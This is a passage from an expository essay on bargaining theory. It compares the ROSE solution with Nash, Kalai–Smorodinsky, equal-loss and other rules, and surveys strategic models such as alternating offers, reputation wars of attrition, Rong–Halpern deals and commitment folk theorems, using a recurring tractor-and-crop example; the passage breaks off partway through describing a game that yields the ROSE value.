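Alice and Bob can each get a payoff of at most 1. On the edge between the concert and the film, each unit Alice gains lowers Bob's payoff by 0.25. The ROSE point on that edge is (0.5, 0.875), with Alice's payoff first. There she falls short of her maximum by 0.5, which converts to 0.125 of Bob's units and so equals his shortfall. The mirror image, (0.875, 0.5), is a ROSE point on the other edge. The Nash solution selects only the film, which is also a ROSE point because both fall short by 0.2 and a corner allows equal weights.

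Now suppose Alice will be stranded across town if they can't agree, which lowers her disagreement payoff to −5. Nash's solution moves to the concert, where Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. The three ROSE points stay the same because neither person's best attainable payoff has changed.

If a friend instead invites Alice to dinner, which she values at 0.4, Bob can no longer expect her to accept the concert. His best attainable payoff falls to 0.9. The first ROSE point moves to (0.7, 0.825), the last moves to (0.8875, 0.45), and the film remains a ROSE point. Nash's solution doesn't move. Alice's ability to walk away therefore affects ROSE only by limiting what Bob can ask for.

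### When fear still pays

This protection works only if something other than Alice's fear of disagreement limits what Bob can get. When people can pay each other without limit, each person's best attainable payoff is everything left after the other gets their disagreement payoff. Falling equally short of these best payoffs then means gaining equally over the disagreement payoffs, so ROSE and Nash give the same result. In Diffractor's example, a seller who values a widget at $5 and a buyer who values it at $13 settle on a price of $9.

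In the tractor deal, if ploughing needs both signatures and Bob keeps the tractor when talks fail, both rules give him 7. If he wrecks the crop instead, both give him 15. A ROSE point is no more resistant to threats than Nash's solution here, because Alice's fear of losing her crop determines the most she will pay.

But suppose Alice has no savings and can pay only out of the 10 that ploughing earns her. With harm as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives Bob all 10, while ROSE gives each of them 5. Under ROSE, Bob would therefore prefer the disagreement point to be that he keeps the tractor, because he would then get 7.

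Oddly, ROSE gives Bob 7 in this version but gave him 4 in the original tractor game. In the original, he could commit only to ploughing, keeping or harming. Here a deal needs both signatures, so he can commit to a price of 10 and refuse to plough for less. Initiative games were meant to exclude this kind of conditional commitment, but describing the deal as needing both signatures allows one. Similarly, the baker who gets a cent for a finished loaf would get half its value to Alice if the sale needed both signatures. An arbitrator using ROSE would have to decide which description is correct before naming a price.

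### Choosing between several answers

A ROSE point always exists when two people can both gain from an agreement. The product of their shortfalls is zero at both ends of the frontier, where one person gets their best attainable payoff, and positive in between. The product therefore has a peak, where the ROSE condition holds. The condition can also hold at a dip between two peaks, as it does at the film. Nash's product of gains has only one peak, so his rule gives one answer.

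No continuous rule can treat people alike and always select a single ROSE point. When both Alice and Bob would get 0 from disagreement, a rule that treats them alike must pick the film. If Alice's dinner invitation becomes worth slightly more than 0.6, the film is no longer a ROSE point, and the only one left is close to (0.894, 0.425). As the invitation's value rises from 0 to 0.6, the ROSE point corresponding to this one stays well away from the others, so the rule must jump at some stage.

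Diffractor's remedy is to bargain again. In the original example, Alice and Bob each get at least 0.5 at every ROSE point. If they treat (0.5, 0.5) as the new disagreement point, the outer ROSE points move to about (0.69, 0.83) and (0.83, 0.69). Each further round removes five-eighths of the remaining distance to the film.

The outermost points can't remain solutions in the next round, although one commenter worried that all the points might. At Bob's favourite ROSE point, his shortfall in the new problem is zero and Alice's is positive, so no positive weights can make the two shortfalls equal. However, the process can end at a point that wasn't originally a ROSE point. When Alice's dinner is worth 0.4, for example, it ends at about (0.8201, 0.7195).

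Each new disagreement point also has to be believable. If the second round failed, Alice and Bob would have to accept 0.5 each even though the film would give them 0.8 each. Another commenter pointed out that one obstinate player could still threaten to ruin everything over the last small difference. Diffractor replied that you can respond in a way that stops obstinate people from gaining. However, the ROSE condition doesn't supply that policy for dealing with threats.

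### Axioms for similar rules

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives both people the same fraction of the distance from their disagreement payoff to their best attainable payoff. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* describes how closely it is related to Nash's solution. Both solutions meet Nash's conditions on symmetry and the scale of utility, and his ban on agreements that everyone could improve on. Adding the independence of irrelevant alternatives to these conditions gives Nash's solution, while adding monotonicity instead gives Kalai–Smorodinsky. With two people, monotonicity means that if new agreements become possible and Alice's best attainable payoff doesn't change, Bob doesn't end up with less.

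Peitler's rule, which maximises the sum of rescaled payoffs, rests on a weaker independence axiom. This axiom requires the solution to stay the same when unselected agreements are removed, but only if the removal doesn't change anyone's best attainable payoff. ROSE points also satisfy it, because the slope and the shortfalls at any ROSE point that remains don't change.

Chun's *equal-loss rule* (1988), which equalizes the unweighted shortfalls, is the closest to ROSE. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) lists the rule's axioms: symmetry, the same ban on agreements that everyone could improve on, invariance to adding a constant to someone's payoffs, and a form of monotonicity. Under this last axiom, adding possible agreements never makes anyone worse off if everyone's best attainable payoff stays the same.

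The next table applies the rules to the evening out.

| Rule | Alice's disagreement payoff is 0 | It is −5 | It is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.8, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Largest rescaled sum | (0.8, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.836, 0.655) |
| Equal loss | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.82, 0.72) |
| ROSE points | (0.5, 0.875), (0.8, 0.8), (0.875, 0.5) | the same three | (0.7, 0.825), (0.8, 0.8), (0.8875, 0.45) |

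A bargaining rule can use best attainable payoffs and still not resist threats. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives Alice less as disagreement gets worse for her, because it also measures her gains from the disagreement point. The rescaled sum has the same problem, because a worse disagreement payoff widens her range of payoffs, which makes each unit of her utility count for less.

The equal-loss rule resists the threat and gives a single answer, but it compares Alice's utility directly with Bob's. If we measured her utility in units half as large, all her payoffs would double, and the rule's answer would change from the film to a coin toss worth about 0.83 to her in the old units and 0.67 to Bob. This dependence on units is acceptable if we know how to compare their utilities. Nash avoided such comparisons, and ROSE also avoids them by taking its weights from the frontier.

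Mariotti and Villar (2005), in *The Nash rationing problem*, showed that it is hard for a rule to give a single answer and also be invariant to units. They studied how to divide losses among people whose claims can't all be met, and proved that no single-answer rule satisfies the obvious counterparts of Nash's axioms.

The evening-out example shows why. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a claim to 1. By symmetry, they must choose the film. Now extend the edge between the concert and the film into an unlimited straight line. If we measure Alice's utility in units four times as large, the two can trade utility one for one along this line. Symmetry then requires equal losses in the new units, which gives (0.5, 0.875) in the old ones. Cutting the set back to the original agreements removes only unselected options, so independence requires the choice to remain (0.5, 0.875), which contradicts the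 choice of the film.

Mariotti and Villar therefore allowed a rule to select several outcomes, and found suitable axioms for one called the Nash rationing solution. It maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that make everyone's weighted losses equal. This is the ROSE condition if each person's claim is their best attainable payoff. So ROSE points in fixed problems had an axiomatic basis 17 years before Diffractor proposed them.

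Sudhölter and Zarzuelo (2013), in *Extending the Nash solution to choice problems with reference points*, put this rule and Nash's into one theorem. A *reference point* is a list of payoffs, one for each person, from which we measure gains or losses. It may or may not be attainable. Their seven axioms require a solution to

- select at least one outcome in every problem;
- waste nothing;
- split one unit equally when people can trade utility one for one and the reference point is zero;
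- adjust correctly when we change the units of someone's utility;
- adjust correctly when we add a constant to someone's payoffs;
- keep a selected outcome when we remove other options and leave the reference point alone; and
- be consistent across combined problems, so that if solutions to two problems add up to an efficient outcome of the combined problem, that outcome solves it.

If the frontier has no corners and its slope is never too close to horizontal or vertical, only one solution satisfies all seven axioms. It gives Nash's solution if we use the disagreement point as the reference point, and the ROSE points if we use the best attainable payoffs. This is the best uniqueness theorem available for ROSE, because none of the axioms is contrived to favour ROSE. But the same axioms support Nash's solution equally well. ROSE's resistance to threats comes entirely from the choice of reference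 point, which the theorem takes as given.

There is a related theorem for people who can pay each other. Curello and Jindani (2025), in *Bargaining with transfers*, consider two towns that must choose a site for a shared park. Site A is worth 10 to the first town and 5 to the second, site B is worth 5 and 8, and either costs 10 to build. Each town makes a claim based on its favourite site. The towns then divide the total equally and adjust for the difference between their claims. For two towns, the first one's payoff before costs is

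½*T* + ½(*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>)

where *T* is the greatest total and *c* is a claim. If the claims are simply the towns' best payoffs, 10 and 8, the first town gets 8.5 and the second gets 6.5. After sharing the cost equally, they have 3.5 and 1.5. ROSE gives the same answer if both towns must approve a site and would get nothing without a park.

Seven axioms lead to a family of such rules. Under the most distinctive axiom, *inverse monotonicity*, adding a site can't benefit a town if the site is worse for that town than the current solution and doesn't raise the greatest total payoff. Each rule in the family has a parameter *t*, which is at least zero. A town's claim is the highest value, over all sites, of its own payoff plus *t* times the total payoff, so a larger *t* weakens claims based on wasteful sites. The axioms don't determine *t*, and ROSE corresponds to *t* = 0.

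These rules all ignore purely destructive options, but only because Curello and Jindani assume that anyone can always throw payoffs away, which means those options are already in the set. The rules also ignore the disagreement point. If we treated Bob's three uses of the tractor as possible joint decisions, the rule with *t* = 0 would give him 2, although he can get 4 by keeping the tractor. The theorem supports ROSE's formula only when neither side can act alone.

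### Doing better than a coin toss

If a coin toss decided who chose the evening, Alice would pick the play, Bob would pick the concert, and each would expect 0.5. Joel Sobel, Hervé Moulin and Roger Myerson all used versions of this *random-dictator* benchmark in the early 1980s. It is natural to require a bargaining rule to give each person at least as much as they expected from the coin toss.

ROSE always meets it. Suppose Alice's favourite attainable agreement gives Bob *y*. The weighted total of payoffs is no higher at that agreement than at the ROSE point, so moving to the ROSE point gives Bob a weighted gain at least as large as Alice's weighted loss. Her weighted loss equals Bob's weighted shortfall from his best attainable payoff. Bob is therefore at least halfway from *y* to that best payoff, and halfway is what he would expect from the toss.

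Diffractor points out that Nash's solution can violate this condition. If Alice would be stranded without a deal, Nash's solution gives her 0, while the coin toss still gives her 0.5. Yet de Clippel proves that Nash's solution satisfies a similar-sounding condition called *midpoint domination*.

The two results are compatible because de Clippel assumes that one person can always gain a little by making the other worse off, all the way down to the disagreement payoff. Bob, as dictator, would then push Alice to −5. A coin toss would give her about −2 on average, so she does better with the 0 she gets under Nash's solution. In Diffractor's version, Bob picks the concert and has no reason to hurt Alice further.

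The assumption fails in a simple case where disagreement gives (0, 0) and the possible agreements are (1, 1), (2, 0) and all mixtures of these three points. The Nash solution is (1, 1). The first person's favourite is (2, 0) and the second person's is (1, 1), so the coin toss gives (1.5, 0.5). This is also the only ROSE point.

This case also shows that Diffractor's condition conflicts with Nash's independence axiom. Suppose we add an agreement at (0, 2), along with all the mixtures it allows. The coin toss then gives (1, 1), and the condition requires that outcome because no attainable agreement makes one person better off without making the other worse off. If we remove the extra agreements, (1, 1) should remain the solution by independence, but the condition then requires (1.5, 0.5).

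On problems that satisfy the textbook assumption, both Nash and ROSE satisfy midpoint domination, so another axiom must separate them. Moulin proved in 1983 that Nash's rule is the only one that gives a single answer and satisfies both midpoint domination and independence. De Clippel replaced independence with *disagreement point convexity*, which requires a solution to remain a solution when the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it.

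ROSE violates disagreement point convexity. Under ROSE, a better fallback for Alice limits what Bob can demand, and a better fallback for Bob limits what Alice can demand, but these limits needn't balance. If Alice and Bob are about to settle on the ROSE point (0.5, 0.875) and the disagreement point moves halfway there, the ROSE point moves to about (0.57, 0.86). Defenders of ROSE must therefore reject the axiom, although it sounds harmless and doesn't mention threats. If failed talks might still end in the same agreement, that possibility seems like no reason to agree to something else.

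Midpoint domination can also support rules that are more sensitive to how bad disagreement is. In *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025) combine it with four other classical axioms to derive a rule for two people. The rule first gives each person half of their best attainable gain over disagreement, then divides the rest equally. Worsening Alice's disagreement payoff lowers her starting point.

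### Threats that act only as limits

Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, separate what people get while no arrangement is in place from what a person or group could get by leaving. A disagreement point usually combines the two. An agreement is *blocked* if some group could leave and make all its members better off. The solution maximises Nash's product of gains over disagreement, considering only unblocked agreements.

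Suppose two people can share 10 if they agree and get nothing otherwise, and they split it equally. If one of them could leave and earn 4, the split is still 5 each, because 5 is better than 4. If that person could earn 7 by leaving, the split becomes 7 and 3. The usual rule would instead treat the outside option as the disagreement point and split the remainder equally, giving that person 7 in the first case and 8.5 in the second.

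Ray and Vohra derive this from six axioms. Five are standard or nearly so: Pareto optimality, invariance to units and added constants, symmetry when no group has any power, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a continuity condition. The sixth, which is new, applies when two agreements are available, nobody blocks either, and the rule selects the first. It requires that there be some way to scale up both agreements, without changing the threats, so that the rule still selects the first. This follows from invariance to units when there are no group threats, but when there are, it prevents the rule from subtracting them from people's payoffs.

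They then require each group's threat to be a solution to its own smaller bargaining problem. With three people, a pair's threat can then help one member and hurt the other. Suppose all three can make 12 together, the first two can make 10 without the third, and no other group can make anything. The first two could leave with 5 each, so they block an equal split of 4 each. But giving just one of them 5 is enough to keep the pair from leaving. The solutions are (5, 3.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 5, 3.5), so one member of the pair gets less than under the equal split.

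This theorem limits how much someone can gain from having an outside option, but not from being able to hurt others. A threat in Ray and Vohra's sense specifies only what the departing group would get, not what everyone else would get. If Bob's harm option determines Alice's disagreement payoff, it lowers her share as much as it does under Nash's rule. If the payoffs without any arrangement are 0 for both and keeping the tractor is only an outside option, Alice and Bob get 5 each. The axioms don't determine which of these descriptions is right.

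### How different rules affect spending on weapons

So far, we have treated the disagreement point as fixed, but people can spend resources to change it. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares bargaining rules by how much they encourage this spending.

In their model, two sides dispute a piece of land. Each first divides its workforce between making guns and making butter, a consumption good that requires land and labour. If they fight, the winner takes all the disputed land, and each side's chance of winning depends on how many guns both have. Because extra land becomes less useful the more a side already has, both prefer a suitable division to fighting. They divide the land by a rule that both know when they choose how many guns to make.

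Anbarci and colleagues compare the equal-gains, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-loss rules for dividing disputed land between two sides that can make guns. A side's disagreement payoff is what it expects from fighting. Its best attainable payoff comes from taking as much land as the other side would give up to avoid a fight. When the two sides are identical, each gets half the land under all three rules, but they make the most guns under equal gains, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal loss. Making guns uses up labour, so both sides are best off under equal loss.

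Under equal gains, making a gun directly improves a side's disagreement payoff, and the other side bears part of the resulting loss in surplus. Under equal loss, making a gun lowers a side's own best attainable payoff and helps it only indirectly, by reducing what its rival could attain.

To show the size of the effect, we suppose that each side has one unit of labour and no land of its own, and that one unit of land is in dispute. Butter output is the square root of land times labour, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the guns. We also apply the Nash and ROSE conditions to this case in the next table.

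| Rule | Labour spent on guns | Butter for each side |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 45.3% | 0.523 |
| Nash | 35.4% | 0.569 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35.0% | 0.570 |
| ROSE | 34.5% | 0.572 |
| Equal loss | 26.8% | 0.605 |

Without guns, each side would produce 0.707. ROSE saves very little compared with Nash here, because fear of fighting determines how much land each side would give up, and therefore the best attainable payoffs. Most of the advantage of equal loss comes from comparing the two sides' butter directly. Under the three rules that ignore units, the division of land in this example depends only on the chances of winning, so lost production doesn't weaken a side's claim.

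Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's solution out of their main comparison because it was hard to analyse, but in simulations it behaved much like Kalai–Smorodinsky. They also compared the rules numerically when the two sides were unequal. Equal loss remained best for both sides unless the differences between them were large, in which case there was sometimes no rule that both preferred. Equal gains and Kalai–Smorodinsky were never best for both.

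A later model, in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds gains from trade. If the gains from trade are large enough, the equal-loss and equal-gains rules can each support peace without weapons, while Nash's solution always leads to some arming. If the gains from trade are small, all the rules lead to arming.

These results give both sides a reason to agree in advance on a rule that pays little attention to threats. But the model assumes that both sides will still follow the rule once they have guns, even though a better-armed side might then prefer to divide the land by a different rule.

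## Attempts to derive the outcome from strategic play

The bargaining rules discussed so far specify how to divide gains but don't explain why anyone would follow them. In the Nash program, researchers look for an explanation by modelling the negotiation itself as a game. For each model, we can ask whether Bob gets more for ploughing if he could also wreck the crop. In some models he gets nothing extra, and in others he gets 10 more. The difference depends mostly on what he can do to Alice while they are negotiating and on which promises he can bind himself to keep.

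### Taking turns to make offers

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, Alice and Bob take turns proposing a price, starting with Alice, until one accepts the other's proposal. Each rejection delays the next proposal by one round. Suppose that each round of delay makes everything they could earn worth 10% less, and that the tractor stands idle while they haggle, so neither earns anything in the meantime.

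Let *v* be the share of the 10 that a person can get when it is their turn to propose. The other person could refuse and propose next, which is worth 0.9*v* today, so they will accept any offer of at least that much. This leaves the proposer with 10 − 0.9*v*. Setting this equal to *v* gives 5.26 for whoever proposes first and 4.74 for the other. As the rounds get shorter, waiting a round reduces the value of a share by less, and both shares approach 5.

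Bob might announce that he will never take less than 9. Rubinstein excluded such bluffs by looking for a *perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's plan is best at every stage, including stages nobody expects to reach. Once Alice has offered 4.74, Bob can't gain by refusing it, whatever he announced earlier.

Rubinstein proved that the game has only one perfect equilibrium, in which the players agree immediately. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2011) recall in *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* that the uniqueness delighted economists, but that immediate agreement did not fit well with strikes and long haggling.

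### Alternatives that beat the deal

Now suppose Bob can respond to any offer by ending the talks and using the tractor for his own work, which pays 4. This doesn't change the outcome, because Alice already has to offer him 4.74, and both know he would lose by leaving. If his own work paid 7, he would leave rather than take 4.74, so Alice would have to offer 7. With short rounds, he gets no more than that. Economists call this the *outside-option principle*. An alternative affects the bargain only if it is better than the deal its owner would otherwise get, and then it only sets a minimum.

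Ray and Vohra's axioms led to the same prices of 5 and 7, whereas the more common method treats the alternative as the disagreement point.

In this model, harming Alice pays Bob nothing, so he would never end the talks to do it. Even if a rival farmer paid him 4.01 to drive over the crop, the price would stay at 5, whereas the equilibrium fallback would rise from 7 to about 17. An alternative can affect the price only through what it pays Bob, not through the damage it does to Alice.

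A model of self-interested bargaining can therefore produce a price unaffected by threats such as wrecking the crop, though that price is 5 rather than the ROSE price of 4. Diffractor's five-axiom theorem allows only 4, but it doesn't apply here because alternating offers violate its maximin axiom. Suppose Bob had to choose at once between ploughing for nothing and pressing the settlement button from the theorem's proof, which gives Alice 6 and him 4. Alice could then be sure of at least 6. In Rubinstein's game, Bob can also profit by doing nothing until she pays, so she ends up with about 5.

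Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared the two ways of treating alternatives with how people bargained. The outside-option principle, which economists now call *deal-me-out*, performed well against the usual method, now called *split-the-difference*. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* extends both rules to agreements that only honesty enforces, and describes an experiment that compares four versions. These differ in which rule they use and in whether the temptation to break one's word affects the predicted deal.

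It is hard to tell from these experiments whether people are reasoning strategically or just prefer equal shares. If Bob's alternative is worth less than half the total, the outside-option principle predicts an equal split, which people might also choose because it seems fair. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had people earn their disagreement payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one person's payoff was more than half the total, which made an equal split unacceptable to that person. Subjects still used their bargaining positions less than theory predicts. This is some evidence that real bargainers don't use every advantage they have, but the advantage here was what people could get elsewhere, so it is little evidence of how they would respond to someone who could hurt them.

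### Harm while the talks continue

In Rubinstein's model, bargainers can't do anything to each other between offers, but many real bargainers can. Two countries negotiating a pollution treaty, for example, go on polluting each other's air until they sign.

Suppose the payoffs in the tractor game are now what Alice and Bob earn per season, including while they negotiate, and that an agreement fixes the price permanently. In one equilibrium, Bob works with his tractor until they agree on a price of 7.

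Another equilibrium is much worse for Alice. Bob damages her crop whenever she refuses one of his offers, and works with his tractor whenever he refuses one of hers. Both expect that if he ever fails to do the damage, the price will be 7 from then on. Doing the damage costs him a little income now, but failing to do it would cost him 10 every season afterwards. A patient Bob therefore carries out the threat, and if rounds are short, Alice agrees to pay 17.

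Requiring every threat to be worth carrying out doesn't eliminate threats, because expectations about the future can make them worth carrying out. Economists found in the early 1990s that alternating-offer games of this kind can have many perfect equilibria, including many with long delays.

### A reputation for stubbornness

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, chose among these equilibria by assuming a tiny probability that each bargainer is a *behavioural type*. In the simplest version, this is someone who always makes the same demand, accepts nothing less, and treats the other side the same way until the demand is met. An ordinary self-interested bargainer can imitate a behavioural type. When both do, they fight a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give in.

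Suppose Bob demands 15 a season and wrecks the crop while he waits. Alice demands 3, which would leave him with 7. Each would get 8 more if the other gave in than by giving in themselves. But Alice loses more by waiting, since she gets −20 instead of the −5 she would get by giving in, a loss of 15. Bob loses only 7, since he gets 0 instead of 7.

In equilibrium, an ordinary person must be indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer. Since Alice loses more by waiting, she will wait only if Bob seems more likely to give in soon. Bob must give in at a rate of 15/8 of the interest rate, and Alice at 7/8 of it.

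This apparent weakness works in Bob's favour. If ordinary Bobs tend to give in quickly, Alice soon comes to believe that a Bob who holds out is truly stubborn. She would become certain of his stubbornness before he became certain of hers, and would then have no reason to wait. In equilibrium they must become certain at the same moment, which is possible only if Alice is very likely to give in at the start.

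Let *η* be the probability that a person who has made one of these demands is truly stubborn, and suppose that it is the same for both. If *λ*<sub>Alice</sub> and *λ*<sub>Bob</sub> are the rates at which they give in, Alice gives in immediately with probability

1 − *η*<sup>1 − *λ*<sub>Alice</sub>/*λ*<sub>Bob</sub></sup>

If *η* is one in a thousand, this is 97.5%. If it is one in a million, it is 99.94%.

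The same reasoning shows how much Bob can demand. When agreements can include payments, the person who loses less by waiting wins. If Bob demands 15, Alice loses 15 by waiting, while Bob loses less than 15 if she offers him less than 15. If he demanded 16, Alice would lose only 14 by waiting, and she could win by offering him 14.5, because he would then lose 14.5 by waiting. Without the harm option, the most he can safely demand is 7. These are the amounts from Nash's 1953 model of threats.

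Abreu and Pearce proved this result for two-player games in general. The payoffs in every equilibrium approach those in Nash's model as stubbornness becomes rarer on both sides, provided it does not become vastly rarer on one side than on the other. The behavioural types must include one on each side who makes Nash's demand and carries out Nash's threat. The other types can be quite varied, and may even change their demands over time or respond to what the other side does.

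Stubbornness alone doesn't make threats useful. In an earlier model by Abreu and Gul, bargainers divide a fixed amount and can't affect each other while they wait. As stubbornness becomes rare in that model, the outcome approaches Nash's ordinary solution. Bob gets his extra 8 because he can do harm during the talks.

This seriously undermines the hope that rational bargainers will ignore threats. Bob doesn't need an umpire to enforce his threat, since the contracts in this model enforce only the final agreement. He rarely has to do much damage either, because Alice nearly always gives in at once. Even if the behavioural types include an Alice who never concedes more because of threats, an ordinary Alice who imitates her will still lose the war of attrition.

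The theorem assumes that truly stubborn people are rare. If many people in Alice's position really would refuse forever, Bob could expect long, damaging fights, and the theorem wouldn't determine what he should demand. It also assumes that Alice can't escape. If she could move to a field beyond Bob's reach and earn 0 there, she would never accept −5, and he would gain nothing by imitating someone who demands 15.

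Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave another argument for the same solution. Nash had suggested how to choose among the equilibria of his 1953 game but had not pursued the idea. Abreu and Pearce developed it, then applied similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's one-off game.

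### Comparing a deal with a selfish reply

People often cooperate when the usual theory implies they shouldn't. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two people each claim between $2 and $100 for identical damaged luggage. If they claim the same amount, both receive it. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus $2 for the person who made it and minus $2 for the other. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Yet when researchers asked members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies, 37 of the 51 who did chose 90 or more, and only three chose 2.

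*Cooperative Equilibrium* (Rong and Halpern, 2018) proposed a concept that predicts such behaviour better. Each player has a benchmark, which is the highest payoff that player could get if the other made a best response. In a *max-perfect cooperative equilibrium*, the players choose strategies that maximize the smaller of their two margins over these benchmarks. The margins may be negative.

Alice and Bob, who share the drainage ditch, each do best to neglect it whatever the other does, so the most either can get against a best response is 1, which is their benchmark. If both maintain the ditch, each gets 4, which is 3 more than the benchmark, and no other pair of strategies gives both a larger margin. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the same method selects claims of $100. Rong and Halpern's explanation is that people can see that if they stopped cooperating, the other person might start making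 best responses too, and both would end up worse off.

This kind of benchmark looks promising for a theory without threats, because it assumes that the other person responds selfishly rather than vengefully. ROSE makes the same assumption about whoever follows. In the tractor game without payments, Alice's benchmark is 0, because Bob would keep the tractor, and Bob's is 4. Bob's ability to wreck the crop doesn't affect the benchmarks, because doing so would lower his own payoff.

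### Deals with a punishment attached

The harm option becomes valuable again when Alice and Bob can make deals. In Rong and Halpern's version with payments, each player can give a trusted third party a proposal specifying what both will do, how much one will pay the other, and a *backup action* for the proposer. If the two proposals agree on what both will do and on the payment, the third party carries out the deal. Otherwise, each player's backup action takes effect.

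Bob can now propose to plough for 30 and to wreck the crop if Alice refuses. She gets −20 either way, so agreeing is a best response, and Bob's benchmark rises to 30. Alice can offer him 4, which he could get anyway by keeping the tractor, so her benchmark is 6. The benchmarks add up to 36, but there is only 10 to share. Minimizing the larger shortfall leaves each of them 13 short of their benchmark, so Bob gets 17 and Alice gets −7.

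If Bob couldn't wreck the crop, the worst he could do to Alice would be to keep the tractor, so he could ask for at most 10. The benchmarks would then be 10 for Bob and 6 for Alice. Each would get 3 less than their benchmark, leaving Bob with 7. Being able to wreck the crop therefore raises his payoff by 10.

In general, write *T* for the greatest total and *g* for the lowest payoff to which a player's opponent can hold them. Bob's payoff is

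½ (*T* + *g*<sub>Bob</sub> − *g*<sub>Alice</sub>)

and Alice gets the rest. With two players, *g* is the same as the maximin payoff, so this is the older method that Carpente and colleagues characterised, which ignores what carrying out a threat would cost.

Rong and Halpern noticed the problem. In one of their examples, a player who is ahead in every outcome of the original game gets only 2 out of a total of 5, because the other player can back up an offer with a damaging action. They put "threaten" in quotation marks because the players move simultaneously and nobody makes an actual threat, but the first player loses as much as if the other had made one.

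They also proved that this is the only solution that satisfies all three of the following axioms. The coco value also satisfies the first two, greatest total and shift invariance. The third, *minimax dominance*, requires that a player whose *g* is at least as high as the other's receives at least as much as the other.

In the tractor game, the proof adds 7 to all of Alice's payoffs and subtracts 17 from all of Bob's. The greatest total is now 0 and each player's *g* is −13, so by minimax dominance the players must get equal amounts, 0 each. Undoing the shifts gives Alice −7 and Bob 17.

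The coco value violates minimax dominance, and Rong and Halpern's solution violates payoff dominance. Minimax dominance already measures each player's strength by how much the other could harm them, so anyone who doubts that threats should count won't accept it.

Rong and Halpern also considered a rule that gives the players fixed default payoffs when there is no deal. The formula then uses these payoffs in place of *g*. Bob gets 5 if the default is nothing for either of them, 7 if he keeps the tractor, and 15 if he wrecks the crop. The assumptions about how people choose are the same in all these cases, but the price ranges from 5 to 17 depending on the rule for refused offers.

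### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A backup action is a simple kind of conditional commitment. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) examines what could happen if both sides could make much more complicated conditional commitments.

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, they cannot both keep their promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on their action. Each player chooses a *device*, which specifies an action for every device the other player might choose.

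One example is a divorce in which each spouse would rather be aggressive, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. A spouse can also go without a lawyer, in which case the other side's lawyer can't react to what that spouse chooses. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other spouse does, so it is an equilibrium for both to hire one and cooperate.

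We can build similar devices for Alice and Bob if we count payments as actions. Alice's device pays 12 if it meets Bob's device, and nothing otherwise. Bob's device ploughs if it meets this device of Alice's, and wrecks the crop if it meets any other. This gives Alice −2 and Bob 12. Alice would get at most −20 by changing devices, and Bob would get at most 4, so neither has a reason to change.

The same construction works for every price from 4 to 30. Without the harm option, it works only from 4 to 10, because the worst Bob's device could do is keep the tractor. Kalai and colleagues proved that a single commitment game can have equilibria at every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what they can guarantee themselves. Economists call such results *folk theorems*, after a similar theorem about repeated games.

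Players could use computer programs as commitment devices. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a strategy, possibly at random. This makes some cooperation possible in one-off games, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it doesn't achieve every efficient outcome.

They illustrate the difficulty with a game in which each of two players can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. Two identical programs that randomise separately can earn at most 3.125 each on average, by fighting with probability 5/8. Tossing a single fair coin to decide which of them fights would earn them 5 each on average.

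Players who don't trust each other can still create such a coin. Each player includes a randomly chosen 0 or 1 in their device. One player fights if the numbers match, and the other fights if they differ. As long as one player chooses at random, the other can't influence the odds.

The folk theorem extends to players who have private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that conditional commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives players no reason to misrepresent what they know and gives each player at least what they can secure for themselves. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal private information only under certain conditions. This sometimes makes full efficiency possible when revealing the information unconditionally would not.

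Both theorems take the available devices as given. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, asked where they come from and proved that a suitable protocol for making commitments can always achieve Pareto efficiency. Such a protocol could prevent Alice and Bob from ending up with a wrecked crop or an unploughed field, but it wouldn't settle the price, because every price for ploughing is efficient.

| Model | Bob's payoff without harm | Bob's payoff with harm |
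|---|---|---|
| Alternating offers, with nothing earned during the talks | 5 | 5 |
| War of attrition between people who might be stubborn | 7 | 15 |
| Deals with a fixed default in which Bob keeps the tractor | 7 | 7 |
| Deals with backup actions | 7 | 17 |
| Conditional devices on both sides | 4 to 10 | 4 to 30 |

Every price in the table is an equilibrium of the game with conditional devices, and so is the ROSE price of 4. Rationality alone therefore doesn't determine the division once people can make rich enough commitments, which is why Kalai and Kalai turned to axioms.

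### A game that would give the ROSE value

We can write down a game whose outcome is the two-player ROSE value by turning the description of an initiative game into explicit moves:

1. A fair coin decides who leads.
2. The leader commits to a strategy and can promise to pay the follower for particular replies.
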